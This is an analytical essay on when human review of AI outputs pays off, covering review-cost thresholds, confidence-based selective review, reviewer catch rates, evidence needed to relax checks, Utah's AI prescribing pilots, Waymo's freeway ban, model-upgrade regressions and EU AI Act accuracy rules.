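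Human review saves money when a domain's error rate is above $c/(rK)$, where $c$ is the cost of a review, $r$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches and $K$ is the cost of an error. If a review costs $5, an error costs $100 and the reviewer catches 75% of errors, the threshold is 5 / 75, or about 6.7%. A perfect reviewer would lower it to 5%, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.05.

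Suppose legal questions make up 10% of the insurer's work, and the model gets 20% of them wrong but only 2% of everything else. The pooled error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. That is below the threshold, so an insurer that knew only the pooled rate would review nothing.

| Per 1,000 answers | Cost of reviews | Errors that get through | Total cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 38 | $3,800 | $3.80 |
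| Review everything | $5,000 | 9.5 | $5,950 | $5.95 |
| Review only law | $500 | 23 | $2,800 | $2.80 |

Reviewing only law saves $1 per answer compared with reviewing nothing. Reviewing everything prevents the most errors, but it costs more than twice as much as reviewing only law, because each review outside law costs $5 and prevents an average of $1.50 worth of errors.

The threshold falls as the cost of an error rises. If a failed bug fix costs $20, as in the earlier example, a $5 review saves money only when the error rate is above 33%. If a wrong dose costs $1,000 on average, the same review saves money above 0.67%. A model that is right 99% of the time on both tasks would therefore need a reviewer for doses but not for bug fixes.

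Reviewers also sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. If they do this to 1% of right answers, and each mistake costs $100, the error rate above which legal answers are worth checking rises from 6.7% to 7.9%. This matters most in domains where the model is very accurate, because nearly every answer there is already right and a reviewer can only make it worse.

### Choosing single answers to review

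The insurer can do better than relying on a domain's average error rate if it knows which answers are doubtful. The same rule applies to a single answer, with one minus the model's confidence in place of the error rate. At the prices above, a reviewer should check every answer with a confidence below 93.3%. Researchers call it *selective answering* when the model abstains below the threshold, and the calculation is the same when a person takes over.

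Suppose the model's confidence is correct in every domain and splits the same 1,000 answers as follows.

| | Answers | Wrong | Confidence | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, high confidence | 50 | 1 | 98% | No |
| Law, low confidence | 50 | 19 | 62% | Yes |
| Other work, high confidence | 860 | 8 | 99% | No |
| Other work, low confidence | 40 | 10 | 75% | Yes |

The reviewers now check 50 legal answers and 40 answers from other work, instead of all 100 legal answers, and the total cost falls from $2,800 to $2,075. Extra checking has diminishing returns, a property that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces to Chow's work. Reviewing the 50 doubtful legal answers catches about 14 errors, while reviewing the other 50 would catch less than one.

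These savings depend on the model's confidence matching its accuracy in each domain. Suppose the model states 95% confidence instead of 62% for the doubtful legal answers. They all pass the threshold, the 19 errors reach the lawyers, and the total cost rises to $3,250. The insurer would have done better to ignore confidence and review every legal answer for $2,800.

Confidence that is too low can cost even more. If the model stated 90% confidence for the 860 answers outside law that are 99% right, reviewers would have to read all of them, bringing the total cost to $5,775.

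One remedy is to correct the model's confidence separately in each domain before applying the threshold. Another is to adjust the threshold for each domain instead. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found that Chow's rule works badly when the probabilities contain large errors, and that they proposed several thresholds tied to the classes. An insurer could tie thresholds to domains instead, for example by sending every legal answer with confidence below 99% to a lawyer.

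The correction doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. A lawyer should read an answer whether it is 40% or 60% likely to be right, so the insurer should use most of its marked answers to check the range around 93%, where accuracy can affect the decision. Checking that range takes many marked answers because wrong answers are rare there.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

The 75% catch rate also varies by domain. A programmer can run a bug fix and see it fail, but a legal answer with an invented precedent may read just like a good one. The table shows how the threshold changes with the reviewer's catch rate, assuming a review costs $5 and an error costs $100.

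| Share of errors caught | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review pays above an error rate of | 5.6% | 6.7% | 10% | 20% |

A reviewer who catches only a quarter of errors barely saves enough to cover the cost of the review, even on legal questions with 20% errors. Under the rule, the insurer would then review less, but the answers would still be unsafe, with each costing $20 in expected errors. If a lawyer could answer from scratch for $15 with 3% errors, the total cost would be $18, so the insurer should use the lawyer for legal questions instead of the model. With a reviewer who catches 75% of errors, the model's answers would cost $10 each, and the insurer should keep using it.

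*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) suggests why reviewers miss errors in some domains more than others. The study covers 79 tasks and 19,000 examples of how people who have seen a model succeed or fail at one thing predict where else it will succeed. Their predictions followed consistent patterns that didn't match the models' actual strengths. More capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. The insurer faces a similar risk, because staff who have watched a model fix bugs for months may trust it with statutes.

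The other study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, was an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. The model made their work faster and better on tasks that suited it. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, although a careful reading of the material led to the right answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those with AI. The consultants were experts who could do the task unaided, so they had the knowledge to spot the mistakes.

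Both studies used models that are now obsolete, and newer models fail on different tasks. But people probably still miss models' errors. When only one of two mathematical answers was right, Arena's voters chose the wrong one about a quarter of the time. A reviewer usually has no second answer to compare, although nobody paid the voters to be careful.

A deployer can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing answers with known errors into their work. If the insurer's lawyers find 30 of 40 such errors, their catch rate is 75%, plus or minus 13 points. The deployer should repeat the test in each domain, using the kinds of errors the model makes, because obvious mistakes would inflate the catch rate.

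A second review helps less than the first. After one review, 5% of the legal answers are still wrong. Another would save 0.75 × 5% × $100 = $3.75 per answer and cost $5, so it is worthwhile only if each error costs more than about $133. This assumes that the reviewers miss different errors, but two lawyers may well fall for the same convincing citation, which would reduce the saving.

### How a model earns less review

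A deployer that starts by reviewing everything in a domain needs a point at which it can stop. A run of clean cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the clean run:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the reviewer finds none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These limits rise to about 4% and 0.8% if the reviewer catches only 75% of errors.

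Under the review rule, review costs more than it saves when the rate of errors found, $e \times r$, is below $c/K$. To show that the rate is that low, the insurer needs about $3K/c$ consecutive cases in which reviewers find no errors.

| Cost of an error | Review pays above an error rate of | Cases without a found error | Cost of these reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 33% | 11 | $55 |
| $100 | 6.7% | 59 | $295 |
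| $1,000 | 0.67% | 598 | $2,990 |
| $10,000 | 0.067% | 5,990 | $29,950 |

In every row, the evidence costs about three times as much as one error. A deployer can therefore relax checks on a model quickly in bug fixing, but may never see enough cases to do so in domains where errors are very expensive.

A zero-error rule often fails good models. If each error costs $100, a domain with a true error rate of 2% doesn't need review, but it has only a 41% chance of completing 59 cases with no errors found. Allowing one error in 93 cases gives the same protection and raises the chance of passing to 59%. Legal questions with a 20% error rate would pass the 59-case test less than once in 10,000 attempts. The insurer should fix the number of cases in advance and not restart the count after an error.

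### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Review loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of them:

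1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation.

To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages slightly differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

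If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be 3%, by the rule of three. But physicians approve those prescriptions first, so this result would reflect the combined performance of the AI system and its reviewers. The better evidence from the first stage is how often the physicians disagree with the system. If they agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 10%.

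The second stage provides the first evidence of what happens when the system acts alone. If none of its 400 new patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about 0.75%. Counting all 500 patients would lower that figure to 0.6%, but would include the 100 whom physicians had protected.

This evidence would be thin for a drug with dangerous side effects, but it is easier to defend here because the pilot limits the harm an error can do. The system can choose only preapproved topical treatments, such as creams, and does not cover severe acne. These limits lower $K$, the cost of an error in the review rule, and so reduce the number of clean cases needed. If each review costs an invented $5 and reviews catch 75% of errors, dropping review at a 5% error rate makes sense when the average error costs less than about $133, which is plausible for an unsuitable acne cream.

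Nolla Health also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. A clinician who sees the recommendation first may accept a mistake, and two careful clinicians may prefer different treatments that would both work.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, sets the level of physician review separately for each class of drugs. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by Dinsmore, a law firm, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and then a random sample of about 10%. A good record with blood-pressure pills therefore doesn't reduce review for antidepressants. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 250 renewals, that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2% in that class. The Utah Department of Commerce's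 *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled or addictive substances, or changing a treatment plan.

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the renewal pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. It warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Counting error-free cases can't rule out this harm, because each renewal may look correct on the day a physician checks it and the harm may appear only long after the 250th case.

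### Dividing spot checks among domains

Once a domain no longer needs full review, spot checks can show whether its error rate is rising. Checking the same percentage everywhere, as in Utah's 10% samples, protects domains with fewer cases less well. Suppose the error rate rises to 5% and reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the cases they check. With 1,000 cases a month, a 10% sample has a 98% chance of turning up at least one error. With 100 cases a month, the chance is only 32%.

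If the aim is to estimate the total cost of errors as precisely as possible, the number of checks $n_d$ in each domain should follow

$$n_d \propto N_d \, K_d \sqrt{e_d\,(1-e_d)}$$

where $N_d$ is the number of answers. This is a standard result from survey sampling, known as Neyman allocation. If a check costs more in some domains, the deployer also divides by the square root of its cost. The next table divides 300 monthly checks among three kinds of work that need no full review.

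| | Answers per month | Error rate | Cost of an error | Checks by volume | Checks by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 6,000 | 5% | $20 | 180 | 82 |
| Letters to customers | 3,000 | 4% | $50 | 90 | 93 |
| Summaries of medical files | 1,000 | 1% | $400 | 30 | 125 |

Medical summaries are a tenth of the work but get over 40% of the checks, because errors in them cost so much. The insurer knows the error rates in the formula only roughly, so it should start with a pessimistic guess for a new domain. It should also give every domain a minimum number of checks. Thirty checks are enough to find at least one error with 99% probability if a domain's error rate jumps to 20%.

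Even with 125 checks, the insurer can't tell whether medical summaries still belong in this group. Review pays for itself when more than 1.67% of these summaries contain errors, and distinguishing that rate from 1% with reasonable certainty takes about 1,700 checks, more than a month's work. But a wrong decision this close to the threshold costs little. At a 1% error rate, reviewing a summary costs $5 and saves $3, so full review would waste $2,000 a month. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the same $5 review would save $15. An insurer that can't monitor a domain closely enough to catch such a jump should therefore keep reviewing it in full.

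Spot checks must be random to give an unbiased error rate. Reviewers should also check the answers with the lowest confidence, but count them separately.

### Permission by domain

A regulator can withdraw permission in one domain and keep it in others, as California did with Waymo's driverless cars. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California had barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

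Waymo's overall record is good, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Even if that figure is correct, it is weak evidence of how the cars handle freeway closures, which make up a tiny share of those miles. California also did not have to wait for an injury. A single mistake at freeway speed can cause serious harm, and repeated failure to recognise closed lanes is evidence of a fault even when the overall crash rate is low. A ban limited to freeways was also much less disruptive than taking the cars off the road altogether.

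OpenAI's coding agents show a similar range of success rates across tasks within the company's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the agents speed up that work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code that serves models to users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't measure only the agents' improvement.

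An average near 46% would be a poor guide to either kind of work. Monitoring may still need more review than serving code, despite its 79% success rate. If a missed fault ruined a training run worth $10,000, monitoring errors would cost an expected $2,100 per task. If tests caught faulty serving code before release, each failure might cost only $200, or an expected $150 per attempt. Under the review rule, people would then check the monitoring first, although the agents are three times as likely to succeed there.

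### Why an upgrade reopens the question

All of this evidence is about one version of a model. Vendors retire old versions, and a new one with a better average can be worse at particular tasks. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 26 physics questions about graphs. The average score rose from 43% to 84%, but on one question it fell from 82% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers.

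Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such losses in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model each of 900 questions and tasks 50 times, with the same settings. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and by more than chance could explain. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and the method almost never found a change. Each table cell gives the change in the average, in points, followed by the shares of items that got reliably better and worse.

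| Upgrade | Graduate-level knowledge (500 items) | Olympiad mathematics (100) | Following instructions (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | +2.3 (8.2% better, 5.0% worse) | +7.3 (17.0%, 6.0%) | +1.9 (11.3%, 8.3%) |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | +1.4 (7.6%, 4.4%) | −4.1 (9.0%, 15.0%) | −3.9 (6.7%, 13.3%) |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | +3.8 (10.8%, 4.8%) | +3.2 (10.0%, 5.0%) | −2.0 (10.7%, 13.3%) |

In the six cases where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items got reliably worse. These shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often gave inconsistent answers. An item that a model always gets right leaves less room for change.

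The models' results by subject show how this could affect the insurer. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on the knowledge test rose by 2.3 points, while medicine fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. Medicine recovered to 74.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the same three models, law rose from 37.3% to 61.3%, then fell to 55.3%. Medicine had only 57 questions and law only six, too few to compare the models in either field, but the changes illustrate why the insurer needs its own test.

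The drop in instruction following with GPT-5.6 Sol came almost entirely from formatting. The strict score fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting deviations. Such deviations count as errors if a program at the insurer reads the answers and fails on a misplaced heading, but a lawyer reading the same answers would hardly notice them.

Running each question once before and once after an upgrade misses many of the items that get worse. Across the three upgrades, 202 items got reliably worse, but single runs showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. Half of the right-to-wrong changes in single runs came from items that had not reliably got worse. Asking each question several times helps, and is practical where a program can mark the answers.

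Newer models sometimes get worse in ways that few tests measure. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), GPT-5 did much worse at holding back advice in 30 emotional-support conversations, dropping 2.44 points (margin of error about 0.75) in ratings given by another AI model. Anthropic's latest models showed no such drop. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that most model families recall more facts with each generation, but Claude Sonnet 4 recalled fewer than Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-4o fewer than GPT-4.

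An upgrade can raise costs even when it lowers the pooled error rate. Suppose a new model halves the insurer's legal errors from 20% to 10% but raises errors in other work from 2% to 2.5%. The pooled rate falls from 3.8% to 3.25%, but the cost per answer rises from $2.80 to $3.00, because lawyers were already catching most of the legal errors and nobody reviews the other work.

The safest policy is to return every domain to full review after an upgrade until it passes its clean run again. With $100 errors, that costs about $300 each time, though the insurer recovers part of that by catching errors. With $1,000 errors, it costs about $3,000, which is a reason to skip upgrades that bring little benefit. A contract can also require approval for changes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs the acne pilot, allows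 changes to the approved proposal and its safety protocol only if all parties sign them. The insurer could ask its vendors for advance notice of new versions and time to test them beside the old ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it sets no minimum percentage. The developer must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

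Article 13 requires those instructions to give the level of accuracy that the developer has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom a deployer will use it. Neither article explicitly requires a separate error rate for each type of task. A developer could arguably declare one overall figure, but a known weakness in one domain seems to be a circumstance that the instructions must mention.

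The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance among its high-risk uses. It doesn't list fixing bugs or answering questions from a company's own lawyers, so the insurer would have to ask for accuracy figures in its contracts for those uses.

Under the Act's original timetable, both articles apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The "digital omnibus", amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On the later timetable, an insurer that buys a pricing system in 2026 has no legal right yet to a declared accuracy figure, so it has to measure the error rate itself before deciding how many prices a person should check.
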